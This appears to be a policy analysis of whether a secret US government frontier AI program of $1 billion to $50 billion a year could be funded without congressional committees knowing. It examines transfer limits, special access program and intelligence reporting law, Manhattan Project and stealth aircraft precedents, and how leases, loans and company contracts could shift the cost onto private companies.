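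The $1 billion program fits under either transfer ceiling, but it would use two-thirds of the Director's allowance, and other agencies want some of that for their own emergencies. The money would also have to come from funds that Congress has not protected, and officials would have to show that the need was urgent and unforeseen, which would be hard to argue about AI in 2026. If the committees accepted that argument, the program could start within the year.

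A $10 billion program exceeds both ceilings combined. The ceilings do not count moves within one account, so in principle the Air Force could ask to shift $10 billion among its own secret research projects. That would take half of its 2026 classified research money from programs that the annex tables list by name, and the committees would have to agree. Asking them for a new appropriation would be simpler. No classified account is large enough to supply the money for a $50 billion program.

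Congress could make a new appropriation for any of the three sums without making it public, by placing it in the classified annex. Officials could then spend the money without reprogramming existing funds, but the committees would have to write the program into the annex themselves.

Reprogramming also solves the problem for only one year. The transfer authority expires with the fiscal year, and the law sets new amounts for the next year. A program started with transferred money in 2026 would have to appear in a later budget request, with its own classified justification.

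### The data center building

Military construction has its own appropriations act, subcommittees and project list. Congress funded it for fiscal 2026 on 12 November 2025, almost three months before the main defense act. The $6 billion transfer authority excludes military construction.

The military services can build small projects without listing each one for Congress, and in recent years the limit has been about $9 million. Congress normally has to authorize any larger project individually, with a place and an amount. Epoch AI earlier estimated that everything other than computing hardware makes up about a third of a data center's up-front cost. At that share, the owned version of the $1 billion program would need nearly $200 million for its building, power and cooling, the $10 billion program about $2 billion, and the $50 billion program almost $10 billion. Some of that would buy equipment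 rather than construction, but even the smallest building would cost far more than the services' limit.

The defense act also gives the Central Intelligence Agency money to build and alter facilities, including leased ones. The money stays available until September 2028. The amount is secret, but it is part of the National Intelligence Program, so that program's notice rules apply.

The government can rent a data center without using the construction account because a company pays for the building. The checks on such arrangements fall under contract law.

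### War, emergencies and lump sums

In wartime, Congress usually provides extra money through a supplemental appropriation, a law passed during the year. When one ran late in 2008, the Pentagon asked Congress for permission to reprogram $9.66 billion to keep paying for Army and defense-wide operations (Rutherford, *Without War Supplemental, Pentagon Asks Congress To Reprogram Funds*). That is almost exactly the middle test sum, so moves of this size can happen. But the money went to soldiers' pay and operations that Congress already knew about, and the Pentagon announced the request publicly.

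Some emergency powers are narrow. A law from the Civil War era lets the military commit more money than Congress has appropriated for food, clothing, fuel, transport and similar needs of its forces, but the list does not include computers. Another law lets the Secretary of Defense carry out construction that Congress has not authorized if the President declares war or a national emergency that requires the armed forces. The projects must support those forces and use construction funds not yet committed. For national emergencies, Congress has capped the total at $500 million, or $100 million if all the work is in the United States. The lower cap would not cover the building for the $1 billion program.

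The 2025 reconciliation law is the best recent example of a lump sum with few conditions. Its $156.2 billion stays available until September 2029. Some provisions did not name the type of account the money should go to, and no accompanying report linked the sums to budget lines, as the Congressional Research Service points out. The 2026 act's conditions on new starts and transfers mostly cover funds "provided in this Act", so by their wording they do not apply to this money. The Pentagon chose the budget lines afterwards, in spending plans it sent to Congress. OMB still had to release the funds, and a footnote to a June 2026 release allows for a classified attachment (OMB, 2026).

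As a result, the committees lacked information about the spending. The law's missile defense money includes $23 billion for Golden Dome, the system that the President ordered in January 2025. A year later, the defense appropriations subcommittees complained that the Pentagon had not supplied complete budget details and that they could not properly assess the program's funding or oversee it. They ordered a full spending plan within sixty days. Congress had thus given one program more than twice the middle test sum before the subcommittees knew in detail what it would buy. They did know that the program existed, because the President's order was public and Congress had voted the money for missile defense.

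A similar law with a broad enough provision could pay for a program of any of the three sizes, and the administration wants $350 billion through reconciliation for 2027. Such a law would reduce what the committees know about the details much more than it would reduce their awareness of the money itself.

### When officials broke the rules

Known breaches are a biased sample because they exclude the ones that stayed hidden. The recorded cases suggest that secrecy from the committees tends to be temporary and that penalties are light.

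In the closest parallel, the House Appropriations Committee reported in July 1999 that the Air Force had started and financed a highly classified program the year before without giving Congress the notice the law required. The committee found out within about a year, but the program stayed secret from the public, and no official is publicly known to have faced charges over it.

Officials had more freedom in spending war money. In *Plan of Attack* (2004), the journalist Bob Woodward wrote that the Pentagon spent some $700 million in 2002 preparing to invade Iraq, partly from funds for the war in Afghanistan, and that Congress knew little about it. The Pentagon disputed his account. If Woodward was right, most of Congress was unaware for many months of a sum approaching the lowest test figure, spent under an emergency law that largely let the Pentagon choose the projects.

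In the largest case, which was not secret, the Trump administration moved about $10 billion of defense money in 2019 and 2020 to build a wall on the Mexican border, after Congress had provided much less than the President wanted. Some of it went through the yearly transfer authority, and $3.6 billion came from military construction projects under the emergency power. The Pentagon told the committees about the first transfer, of $1 billion, and went ahead even though House committee leaders refused to approve it.

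The Pentagon could move money to the border wall in 2019 without the committees' approval because that approval is mostly a matter of custom. The Supreme Court decided in 1983 that Congress can't veto executive decisions except by passing a law, so a committee that objects to a transfer has to rely on its power over the next budget. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found the 2019 transfers lawful. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2020, but the Supreme Court had already let the spending continue because the challengers probably had no right to sue. President Biden halted work on the wall in January 2021, before the Supreme Court had decided whether the transfers were legal. Congress capped emergency construction spending in the fiscal 2021 defense law, which it passed over President Trump's veto.

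The border wall shows that an administration willing to defy the committees can spend $10 billion over two years on something Congress declined to fund. But the spending was public. The Pentagon gave notice of the transfers, opponents sued within days of the emergency declaration, and newspapers listed the construction projects that lost funding.

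## Which members of Congress see classified spending

All 535 senators and representatives can vote on the classified budget, but few of them read it. The bill that reaches the House or Senate floor contains only lump sums. Committee staff write the breakdown of the secret part in a classified annex, which they keep in guarded rooms. Three laws normally have such an annex each year. The defense appropriations act supplies the money, the defense authorization act approves programs and sets policy, and the intelligence authorization act does the same for the intelligence agencies.

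Members of Congress need no security clearance, because their office entitles them to see classified information. House members can generally read the intelligence annex after signing an oath of secrecy. But few seem to think it worthwhile, since they have to go to the committee's rooms, usually without an aide, and can't repeat what they read in open debate.

The members who regularly see classified spending sit on six panels: the defense subcommittees of the two appropriations committees, the two armed services committees and the two intelligence committees. The House defense subcommittee has 18 members, House Armed Services has almost 60, and the other four panels have roughly 15 to 30 each. Many members sit on two panels, so the total is perhaps 140, about a quarter of Congress. Far fewer know about any one program, because the intelligence committees don't ordinarily review a secret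 bomber and most members of the armed services committees don't see the CIA's budget.

Staff do most of the reading. The six panels employ a few hundred people, only some of whom can see special access programs. Each defense appropriations subcommittee relies on perhaps one or two dozen professional staff, who each follow many programs. They know budgets very well and would be hard to mislead about an unexplained $10 billion. Few have worked in an AI laboratory, so they would find it harder to judge whether an order for 150,000 chips is sensible.

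### How closely the committees look

Members of Congress have little time to examine defense spending in public. On 30 April 2026 the House defense subcommittee held its hearing on the $339 billion request for the Air Force and Space Force. According to an opinion column in The Cipher Brief, the hearing lasted 53 minutes and stopped for a floor vote after only seven of the thirteen members present had asked their questions. If that time were divided in proportion to spending, a $10 billion program would have received about a minute and a half.

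Public hearings are a poor measure of the attention secret programs get, because members discuss those programs in closed sessions and staff question program managers all year. Congress trimmed the small transfer by $20 million, which shows that somebody reads the forms, but the committees can still miss large sums.

In 1994 the Senate Intelligence Committee complained publicly that the National Reconnaissance Office had not properly told it the cost of the agency's new headquarters near Washington, which was more than $300 million. The agency replied that it had supplied the figures, though in pieces. The next year, officials and reporters found that the agency had built up more than $1 billion in unspent money without its overseers realizing how much there was. Later audits put the sum at several billion. The agency's director and his deputy lost their jobs.

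That case offers some evidence that $1 billion could escape the committees' notice, but the money was unspent funding for satellite programs that Congress had already approved. Budget staff examine a program's funding request more closely than its leftover money. An agency that spent leftover money on a new AI laboratory would still have to sign contracts and hire people, and it would break the rules on new starts if it told nobody.

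### The law on special access programs

Congress wrote reporting rules for the Pentagon's special access programs in December 1987, after a decade of rapid growth in secret weapons spending. The rules are in section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. The main rule bars the Pentagon from starting a special access program until thirty days after it has notified the defense committees. Under section 119, these are the armed services and appropriations committees of each chamber and the two defense appropriations subcommittees, but not the intelligence committees.

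Section 119 also provides for two yearly reports:

- **Existing programs, by 1 March:** the total requested for all special access programs and, for each one, a short description, its milestones, its cost in every past year, its estimated total cost, and its estimated cost in the current year, the budget year and the four years after that.
- **New programs, by 1 February:** the reason for special access, the estimated total cost, and any existing programs with similar technology or a similar mission.

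The managers of a classified frontier AI program would have to estimate its costs for the five years after the current one, although computing costs at the leading AI companies have tripled or quadrupled each year. They would also have to list similar work, including the Pentagon's unclassified AI projects, so the committees could ask why the government needed the classified program as well.

The Secretary of Defense can withhold information from these reports after deciding, case by case, that including it would harm national security. The Secretary must then give the information, and the reason for withholding it, to the chair and senior minority member of each of the six bodies. Officials call a program handled this way a waived special access program. At most twelve legislators would receive its details, and fewer if one person led two of the bodies.

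This waiver covers only the two yearly reports and a further report on changes in a program's classification. Its wording does not cover the thirty-day notice, so the full committees should still learn that a waived program is about to start, though perhaps little more. The waiver also does not change the appropriations process, in which the subcommittees' staff have to write an amount into the annex. They could write in $100 million on the word of their chair, but they seem unlikely to do so year after year for $10 billion.

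A note in the official text gives 31 December 2021 as the end date for the two yearly reports, under a 2016 law that ended many Pentagon reports. Unless a later law restored them, the committees now depend on the thirty-day notice, the classified budget books and their own questions. By contrast, section 119a requires yearly reports on Pentagon programs that use lighter access controls than special access programs. It also bars the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence from cutting off the defense committees' existing access to classified programs, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119a*.

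Similar duties apply outside the Pentagon, including in the Department of Energy, where the Harrises would probably put a national AI project. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs* requires the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of that department that maintains nuclear weapons, to report its special access programs and their costs to the defense committees every February. The U.S. Code's *Reports relating to certain special access programs and similar programs* sets the same deadline for the other departments and agencies it covers.

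### Intelligence programs and covert action

Sections 3091 to 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code govern what the President and the agencies must tell the intelligence committees. The general rule is that they must keep the committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that have not yet begun. An agency can then proceed without the committees' approval, although a neighboring section generally limits it to activities for which Congress has specifically authorized the money.

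Agencies must inform the committees about ordinary intelligence work, but only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters. An agency might cite that phrase to keep a technique or a source's name out of a briefing, but it would be a weak excuse for hiding an entire program that costs more than the National Security Agency did in 2013.

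The President must sign a written finding that a covert action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security, and must normally report the finding to both intelligence committees before the action starts. In extraordinary circumstances the President may instead tell only the "Gang of Eight": the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Within 180 days the President must either give all members of both committees access to the finding or explain again why access must stay limited.

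An AI program could not lawfully fit under this procedure. Covert action means trying to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role, and the definition excludes work whose main purpose is to collect intelligence. Training a model in Texas is not an attempt to influence conditions abroad. Using the finished model to sabotage a foreign laboratory might well be covert action, but the finding would cover only the sabotage, and the data center would remain an ordinary item in a classified budget.

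The White House has sometimes briefed fewer members than the law appears to require. From 2001 the National Security Agency intercepted some Americans' international communications without court orders, and for more than four years the White House briefed mainly the Gang of Eight and a few others. The Congressional Research Service later concluded that this appeared inconsistent with the law, because the program was intelligence collection rather than covert action. Newspapers exposed the program in December 2005, and the full intelligence committees received briefings the next year. It cost far less than $1 billion a year, too little to stand out in an agency's budget.

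Except for covert action, any of these routes could lawfully be used for an AI program: an ordinary classified program, a special access program, an intelligence program, or a special access program in the Department of Energy. In each case, somebody on at least two committees in each chamber would have to know about the program.

### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb

People who believe that a huge program can be hidden from Congress usually cite the Manhattan Project. The story became popular again in January 2024, when Catie Edmondson of *The New York Times* described how a few legislators slipped the money into a wartime spending bill. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024) reports that Stanford historian Barton Bernstein objected that most of her account had long been known and that it contained errors. Older government records support the outline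 of the story but show that more people knew something about the project than in the popular version.

Secrecy from Congress was deliberate from the start. At the end of 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, told President Roosevelt that building the bomb would cost about $400 million. He wrote that defending the request before a congressional committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" of the project, and advised Roosevelt to ask Congress for a sum that the president could spend at his own discretion. According to *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011), Bush also feared that no committee would believe the bomb was more than science fiction.

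By July 1945 the government had spent around $2.2 billion, about five times the estimate. Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* converts that to about $37 billion in today's dollars.

At first the Army paid for the Manhattan Project from money it already had. It had wide latitude to do this because wartime appropriations were mostly lump sums with few line items. In a secret memo to Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson named two sources, the appropriation for the Army's Corps of Engineers and an account called "Expediting Production", which Patterson supervised. These were enough while the project was fairly small.

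They stopped being enough when the project's leaders estimated they would need at least $600 million for fiscal 1945, which began in July 1944. At *Scientific American*'s conversion rate, that is about $10 billion today, the middle test sum. Roosevelt told Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, to brief the leaders of both parties.

Members of Congress were briefed in two groups, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a government history. On 18 February 1944, Stimson, Bush and Marshall met Speaker Sam Rayburn, House majority leader John McCormack and minority leader Joseph Martin in Rayburn's office. Stimson gave the cost so far and the amount still needed. Bush explained the science and the likely power of the weapon, and Marshall explained what it could do for the war. The three congressmen promised to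 steer the money through committee without revealing its purpose.

In June Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators, with the War Department's budget officer in place of Marshall. The senators were the majority leader, Alben Barkley; the minority leader, Wallace White; and Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, the leading Democrat and Republican on the subcommittee that handled the Army's money. Edmondson said in a Statecraft interview, *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, that one senator learned of the meeting from a phone call an hour beforehand and was instructed not to tell his staff where he was going.

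According to Edmondson, Congress then voted $800 million under "Expediting Production". She read the floor debates in both chambers and found nobody who questioned the item.

Rayburn also protected the secret in person. He later told a historian that he once saw one of the seven talking to a reporter and looking guilty. He took the reporter aside and told him a good American would not write the story, and the reporter never did.

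### What the other members knew

By the end of 1944, the seven leaders were the only members of Congress whom the War Department had told about the bomb itself. Many other members knew that a very large and expensive project was under way. *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) describes secret sessions in which Patterson and Marshall told the House subcommittee on military appropriations about the project in general terms and explained that it was the reason for the large sums requested for the Corps of Engineers and for "Expediting Production".

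In February 1945 that account ran short. Patterson and the budget officer asked a second House subcommittee, which dealt with shortfalls, to let them move other War Department money into it, a step close to what officials now call a transfer. They told the members that the money was for a highly secret project under the President's direction, and that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far. They refused to answer several questions. The subcommittee raised no objection.

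The project's sites employed 120,000 people, and members also heard rumors of waste and expensive housing from their constituents. Patterson reported "a growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress because members could get no official information.

Officials individually rebuffed the most persistent questioners. When Senator Harry Truman's committee investigating waste in war contracts decided to visit the plutonium works in Washington state, the War Department refused to allow it. According to Wellerstein, Truman still worked out part of the project's aim and let it slip to a constituent.

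Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, was harder to put off. He inspected military sites at his own expense, and his suspicions grew when the Army kept him out of its plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. On 24 February 1945 he told Patterson that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson claimed not to know what the project was for. Two friendlier Republicans suggested showing Engel a rough list of costs for land, roads, housing and factories. Patterson recommended this to Stimson and expected it to satisfy Engel "for the time being", but Engel agreed not to object on the House floor only after Stimson and a senior colleague promised him a visit.

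In May 1945, Engel and four other members of the House Appropriations Committee spent two days at Oak Ridge and came back willing to support the next year's budget. By then the government had told at least a dozen legislators a good deal about the project, and two subcommittees knew that it existed and took a large share of the Army's money. Its purpose stayed secret, but the committees had noticed the project in the sense that applies to the test sums.

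Even that secrecy depended on wartime conditions. In June 1943 the government asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, and Army staff checked some 370 newspapers. Security officers still opened more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Soviet spies inside the project knew far more about the bomb than almost anyone in Congress did.

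### Stealth aircraft

For later secret weapons, by contrast, the defense committees approved the money while the rest of Congress knew little about it.

The F-117 stealth fighter cost about $6.6 billion, including 59 production aircraft. Over roughly a decade, that was somewhat less than $2 billion a year in today's money, or nearly twice the lowest test sum. A small group on the defense committees approved the funding from the late 1970s, while other members could only guess about the program. In 1986 a toy company was selling a model that looked little like the real plane, and Representative Ron Wyden complained that it was on sale while he, as a member of Congress, was not allowed to see the secret aircraft.

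Spending on the B-2 stealth bomber came much closer to the middle test sum. President Reagan publicly announced plans for a stealth bomber in October 1981, but its cost and design were secret. The committees approved the money each year. In mid-1989, some months after first showing the aircraft in public, the Air Force estimated the full price at about $70 billion for 132 bombers. It had already spent more than $20 billion, an average of roughly $7 billion a year in today's money. Once all of Congress could debate the price, support fell, and the Air Force ended up with 21 bombers.

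Committees can know about a program without understanding its condition, as happened with a third aircraft, the Navy's A-12 stealth attack plane. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney assured Congress that the A-12, a special access program, was on course. About five weeks later its makers admitted that they could not build it for the agreed price. Cheney canceled it in January 1991, after the government had paid more than $2.5 billion.

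The B-2 bomber is the best available precedent for a $10 billion AI program. Its history suggests that the committees would keep the AI program's details secret for most of a decade, and that funding would be at risk once the full price was public. No known secret program is comparable to the $50 billion program.

### Would the bomb's method work today?

Size alone would not prevent it. The $600 million request for the bomb was about 0.7% of the roughly $83 billion spent on national defense in fiscal 1945, and the middle test sum is about 0.9% of the discretionary defense request for 2027. The test sum is a far smaller share of the economy than the bomb was at its peak, when the bomb took a share worth about $122 billion today.

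The leaders' willingness to cooperate has not obviously changed either. Many people on Capitol Hill told Edmondson that such a secret could not be kept now, because a member would reveal it for the attention. She was less sure, because in her experience senior members of the intelligence and armed services committees tend to keep things to themselves, and few others would know about such a program. Cynthia Kelly, who founded the Atomic Heritage Foundation, told *Scientific American* that keeping such a project secret from Congress and the press would be impossible today. But she recalled only one or two senators agreeing to the bomb's funding, when four senators and three House leaders had.

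The strongest reason to doubt that a department could again secretly fund a project like the atomic bomb is the oversight rules Congress has added since. Neither intelligence committee existed until the 1970s, and the thirty-day notice dates from 1990. Roosevelt's officials could fund the bomb from an engineering account because Congress had placed few conditions on that account. Today the tables in the classified annex are binding, and moving even $15 million into a line without approval breaks a limit. In 1944 the War Department chose which members of Congress to tell. A department that did so now would break several laws, and dozens of staff would have documents showing the violations.

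Reconciliation money is the main exception. It is the nearest modern equivalent of the wartime lump sum. Ken Calvert, the chairman of the House defense subcommittee, said at the April hearing that it bypasses the annual process Congress uses for oversight. For 2027 it would include $17.5 billion for Golden Dome alone. Senator Angus King told the Secretary of Defense that a quarter of the defense budget was becoming "essentially a slush fund". Both men still knew what the largest sums were for, because the administration had told them. A program could stay hidden from them only if the law's wording were broad and the spending plan vague. Even then, they would probably ask about a missing $10 billion, much as Engel did.

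The table lists the people who would learn that an AI program exists if officials obeyed the reporting laws. It leaves out leaks, contractors and anything visible on the ground.

| Type of program | $1 billion a year | $10 billion a year | $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classified defense program | The defense committees and their cleared staff | The same people, with much closer questioning | The same people; other members and the public would see a jump in the totals |
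| Special access program | The defense committees, thirty days before it starts, and a smaller group of staff | The same | The same, with a visible jump in the totals |
| Waived special access program | Up to twelve leaders in detail; the committees would know little beyond its existence | The same on paper, but appropriators would probably demand the details | Twelve people could not realistically keep the details to themselves |
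| Intelligence program | The intelligence committees and the defense appropriations subcommittees | The same | The same; the published intelligence total would jump |
| Energy Department special access program | The defense committees and the appropriators for that department | The same | The same; the department's budget would roughly double |
| Covert action | Not a lawful way to build a model | Not lawful | Not lawful |
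| Reconciliation lump sum | The members who wrote the provision, and the committees once they received a spending plan | The same, and all of Congress would see the sum | All of Congress and the public would see the sum, though perhaps not its purpose |

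## When private companies carry the cost

Every check so far has assumed that the government pays for the whole program, but it may not have to. AI companies have already spent their investors' and customers' money on computers and trained models that a classified program could use. An agency could buy access to a finished model, adapt one on its own secret network, or get a company to do work that investors fund. The classified budget line would then only have to cover what the agency itself pays, which could be far less than the program's total cost.

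### What the Pentagon already buys

In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). The four contracts total at most $800 million, less than the smallest test sum.

The deals that matter more for secret work have no published price. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced that eight companies would run AI on its networks for secret and top secret data. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) lists them as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which owns xAI. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some were already under contract and others were still settling the details.

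Anthropic is missing from the list because it insisted on limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused those terms and labelled the company a supply chain risk. By September about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael had reason to make the move sound easy, since the Pentagon and Anthropic were in court. Even so, replacing a finished model within months costs far less than training one. The dispute also shows the weakness of relying on a supplier, which can refuse a use the agency wants.

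Agencies have rented classified computing for more than a decade. Amazon opened a data center region for top secret work in 2014 and one for secret work in 2017. In December 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion through 2028. The National Security Agency has a separate contract with Amazon worth up to $10 billion, which became public in 2021 because Microsoft, a losing bidder, protested the award. These totals cover many years and many uses. *Oracle awarded 10-year $7 billion Pentagon deal* (Collins, 2026) describes a contract that averages $700 million a year and combines existing software licenses, but does not buy AI computing.

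Companies may also build on federal land. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, for AI data centers and power plants. That October the Air Force offered companies leases on about 3,100 acres at five bases. The tenants would pay for construction. The sites and acreage are public, and the military generally has to report a large lease to congressional committees before signing it. However, a lease does not identify whose work runs in the data center.

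### The bill for a rented run

If an AI company shared its methods with an agency that wanted its own model, the agency could train one without paying for failed experiments. Outsiders guess that two leading models from early 2026 each took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train. At 30% utilization, that much computation takes 936 million H100-hours, which would cost $2.6 billion at October's rental price of $2.74 an hour. A run at the top of the extrapolated range, 3×10²⁷ FLOP, would cost $7.7 billion.

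Those prices assume that someone will rent out 390,000 H100s for the smaller run, or 1.2 million for the larger one, for only 100 days. Most such chips are already in use, so an owner would probably insist on a longer contract. A full year's rent comes to $9.4 billion for the smaller fleet and $28 billion for the larger one. Newer chips rent for about 40% more per unit of computing, and guarded sites would add to the price.

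### The bill for an adapted model

Adapting a finished model is much cheaper. The agency would need a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, to run on a network cut off from the internet. It would then train the model further on secret data. One possible yearly budget looks like this:

| Item | Assumption | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| License and help from the company | The ceiling of one July 2025 contract | 200 |
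| Further training | A tenth of the computing for a 10²⁷ FLOP run | 260 |
| Running the model | 10,000 H100-equivalents, rented all year | 240 |
| Government staff | 200 people at $500,000 each | 100 |
| Total | | 800 |

Only the chip prices and the contract ceiling come from published figures. A company might want far more than $200 million for a copy of its most valuable property. The other large uncertainty is how heavily the model would be used, since using 100,000 chips would raise the cost of running it to $2.4 billion.

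| What the government pays for | $ billion | $1 billion program | $10 billion program | $50 billion program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting a finished model for a year | 0.8 | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| Renting chips for a 10²⁷ FLOP run, 100 days | 2.6 | 2.6 times | 26% | 5% |
| Renting chips for a 3×10²⁷ FLOP run, 100 days | 7.7 | 7.7 times | 77% | 15% |
| The same chips as for the larger run, rented for a year | 28 | 28 times | 2.8 times | 56% |

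Any budget with room for the $1 billion program would also have room for an adapted model, but not for a rented training run. The agency would also need another, larger run the next year to keep up.

A third option, paying by use, can cost less still. Under an October 2026 agreement, government bodies get 40% off Anthropic's usage prices with no minimum spending, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. Anthropic estimates that the government could save $1 billion. If all of that saving came from the discount, agencies would pay $1.5 billion over a period that the company has not specified. The agreement covers work only up to the sensitive unclassified level, but the figure gives a sense of the scale of spending.

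The challenge therefore succeeds for an agency that only wants to use frontier AI in secret. But in that case the frontier program belongs to the company, and the public knows about it. Any advantage over a foreign government that rents the same model must come from the agency's secret data or from models the company has not released.

### When investors build the computers

Private money could also pay for government-only machines. In November 2025, Amazon promised to invest up to $50 billion in nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing for US government customers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon announces $50B investment to expand AI and supercomputing capabilities* (2025). That is about $38 billion per gigawatt, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for a commercial site. Construction was due to begin in 2026.

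The finished network probably couldn't complete a 3×10²⁷ FLOP run in 100 days, although its total capacity would be enough at the earlier rate of a million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. Amazon will divide that capacity among three sets of data centers, for top secret, secret and sensitive unclassified work, which it keeps apart for security. It also has more than 11,000 government customers to serve. The announcement doesn't include a completion date or the share of capacity each set will get.

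Investors will want their money back. By Epoch AI's figures, 1.3 gigawatts costs $11 billion to $17 billion a year over the life of the equipment. Amazon can rent spare commercial machines to anyone, but only agencies and their contractors can use a top secret region, so the government would pay most of the cost through its cloud bills. Amazon's investment lets agencies pay later, and Amazon takes the loss if they buy less than it expected.

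The government can buy trained models cheaply because millions of other customers share the cost. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The government loses the benefit of sharing costs when it asks for something only it can use.

Budget rules also limit the saving. OMB generally treats a long lease on a facility built to the government's specifications as a purchase and requires budget authority for the full value at the start. Under that rule, an agency can't spread the budget cost of a custom-built $10 billion data center over years of rent. A cloud contract with no minimum purchase avoids this problem but gives the company no guaranteed sales to show its investors. The Pentagon's open request for $46 billion of AI infrastructure suggests it does not expect private money to cover its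 needs.

### How a small appropriation supports a large loan

The Office of Strategic Capital (OSC), which the Pentagon calls its internal investment bank, lends to companies in industries that matter for defense. For 2027 the Department of War requested $20 billion to use against $200 billion of lending authority that Congress granted in the 2025 reconciliation law. The ratio works because federal budgets record a loan at its expected cost rather than its size:

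*Credit subsidy = amount lent − present value of expected repayments and fees, after defaults*

Present value is what future money is worth today, allowing for interest. If OSC lends $10 billion and expects to recover $9 billion in present value, the subsidy is $1 billion, and Congress has to appropriate only that amount. The Treasury borrows the other $9 billion through a separate account that budget totals leave out.

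The 2027 request implies a subsidy rate of 10%, at which $20 billion would support $200 billion in lending. Riskier loans need a higher rate, and at 25% the same $20 billion would support only $80 billion. The 10% rate is an official estimate. CBO's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* compares the method required by law with "fair-value" accounting, which usually produces a higher cost because it adds the return that private investors would demand for the same risk.

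If a borrower's only customer is a secret government program, the loan repayments also come from that program's classified line. A $10 billion loan repaid over five years at 5% interest takes $2.3 billion a year. Borrowing would cut the first year's budget authority from $10 billion to about $3.3 billion, including the subsidy, and leave four more years of payments. The rule on leases could still move the full price into the first year.

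OSC has lent little so far. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Strategic Capital* describes equipment loans of $10 million to $150 million each. The largest loan would buy about 4,000 H100-equivalents, including their share of a building's cost. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Investment Office Would Expand Reach With Funding Boost* (2026) reported that the office had provided $1.25 billion by May 2026, some of it conditional. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026) puts the subsidy at $0.3 billion in 2025 and $1.4 billion in 2026.

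The $20 billion depends on a new reconciliation law. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and analysts cited in the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* think the law probably won't pass. Without it, the 2027 request for subsidies is $216 million, which would support about $2.2 billion of loans at a 10% subsidy rate.

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can promise to buy a set amount of a product at a set price if the producer finds no other buyer, and a bank will lend against that promise. If other buyers take everything, the government may pay nothing. The Pentagon asked for $23.6 billion for loans, purchase commitments and similar aid in 2027, and another $6.4 billion for critical minerals, also through reconciliation. The stated uses include missile parts, castings, batteries, microelectronics and chip packaging, but not data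 centers.

The Pentagon wants $1 billion to start a National Security Investment Fund that could buy stakes in companies, with AI hardware among its targets. After that, the fund would pay for itself from returns and asset sales, with no further appropriations, so Congress would have fewer occasions to ask about it than about a program that needs new money every year.

### What companies must disclose

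Companies that sell shares to the public have to report their finances to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Before its November 2026 listing, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in contractual obligations, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. The company left the table of these obligations blank in its first confidential draft, five confidential amendments and the first public version, then filled it in a week later. The prospectus also names the suppliers behind its large computing contracts.

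Customers are less visible. Protos' *LIVE* reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue, roughly $8 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. A buyer spending $1 billion a year would not stand out, but one spending $10 billion a year would have paid $7.5 billion over those nine months, nearly as much as all five together.

Accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that provides at least 10% of its revenue, though not the customer's name. The whole federal government counts as one customer. Larger suppliers can therefore receive more from the government without disclosing it. Amazon had revenue of more than $700 billion in 2025, so even $50 billion a year would stay below the threshold. Some suppliers publish no accounts. OpenAI, for example, expects to list its shares only next year, as Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*.

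Secrecy law overrides many of these disclosure requirements. A 1968 rule, reproduced in the eCFR's *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy*, requires a company to leave classified information out of its share registration. The government then files a statement that the missing material is classified or under review. The Code of Federal Regulations applies the same bar to regular reports and proxy statements. An investor might therefore learn that a company has left something out, but not what it is.

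The *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977* requires listed companies to keep accurate books, but it exempts anyone cooperating with a national security agency if the agency's head orders it in writing under presidential authority. Each order must set out the specific facts it applies to, and it expires after a year unless the agency head renews it. Every October the agency must send a summary of its orders to the House and Senate intelligence committees. According to a 1977 explanation in the SEC Historical Society's archive, the exemption should not block SEC inquiries into misuse.

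### Who would still learn of it

The public loses the most visibility when private companies carry the cost. An $800 million bill is smaller than the ordinary yearly changes in one classified budget line, and the supplier's accounts do not have to show it. Lending is easier to see. OpenOMB's *Defense Strategic Capital Credit Loan Financing Account* shows that officials raised OSC's borrowing authority from $4.1 billion to $6.1 billion in one step. A $10 billion loan would more than double that authority, though the record does not have to name the borrower.

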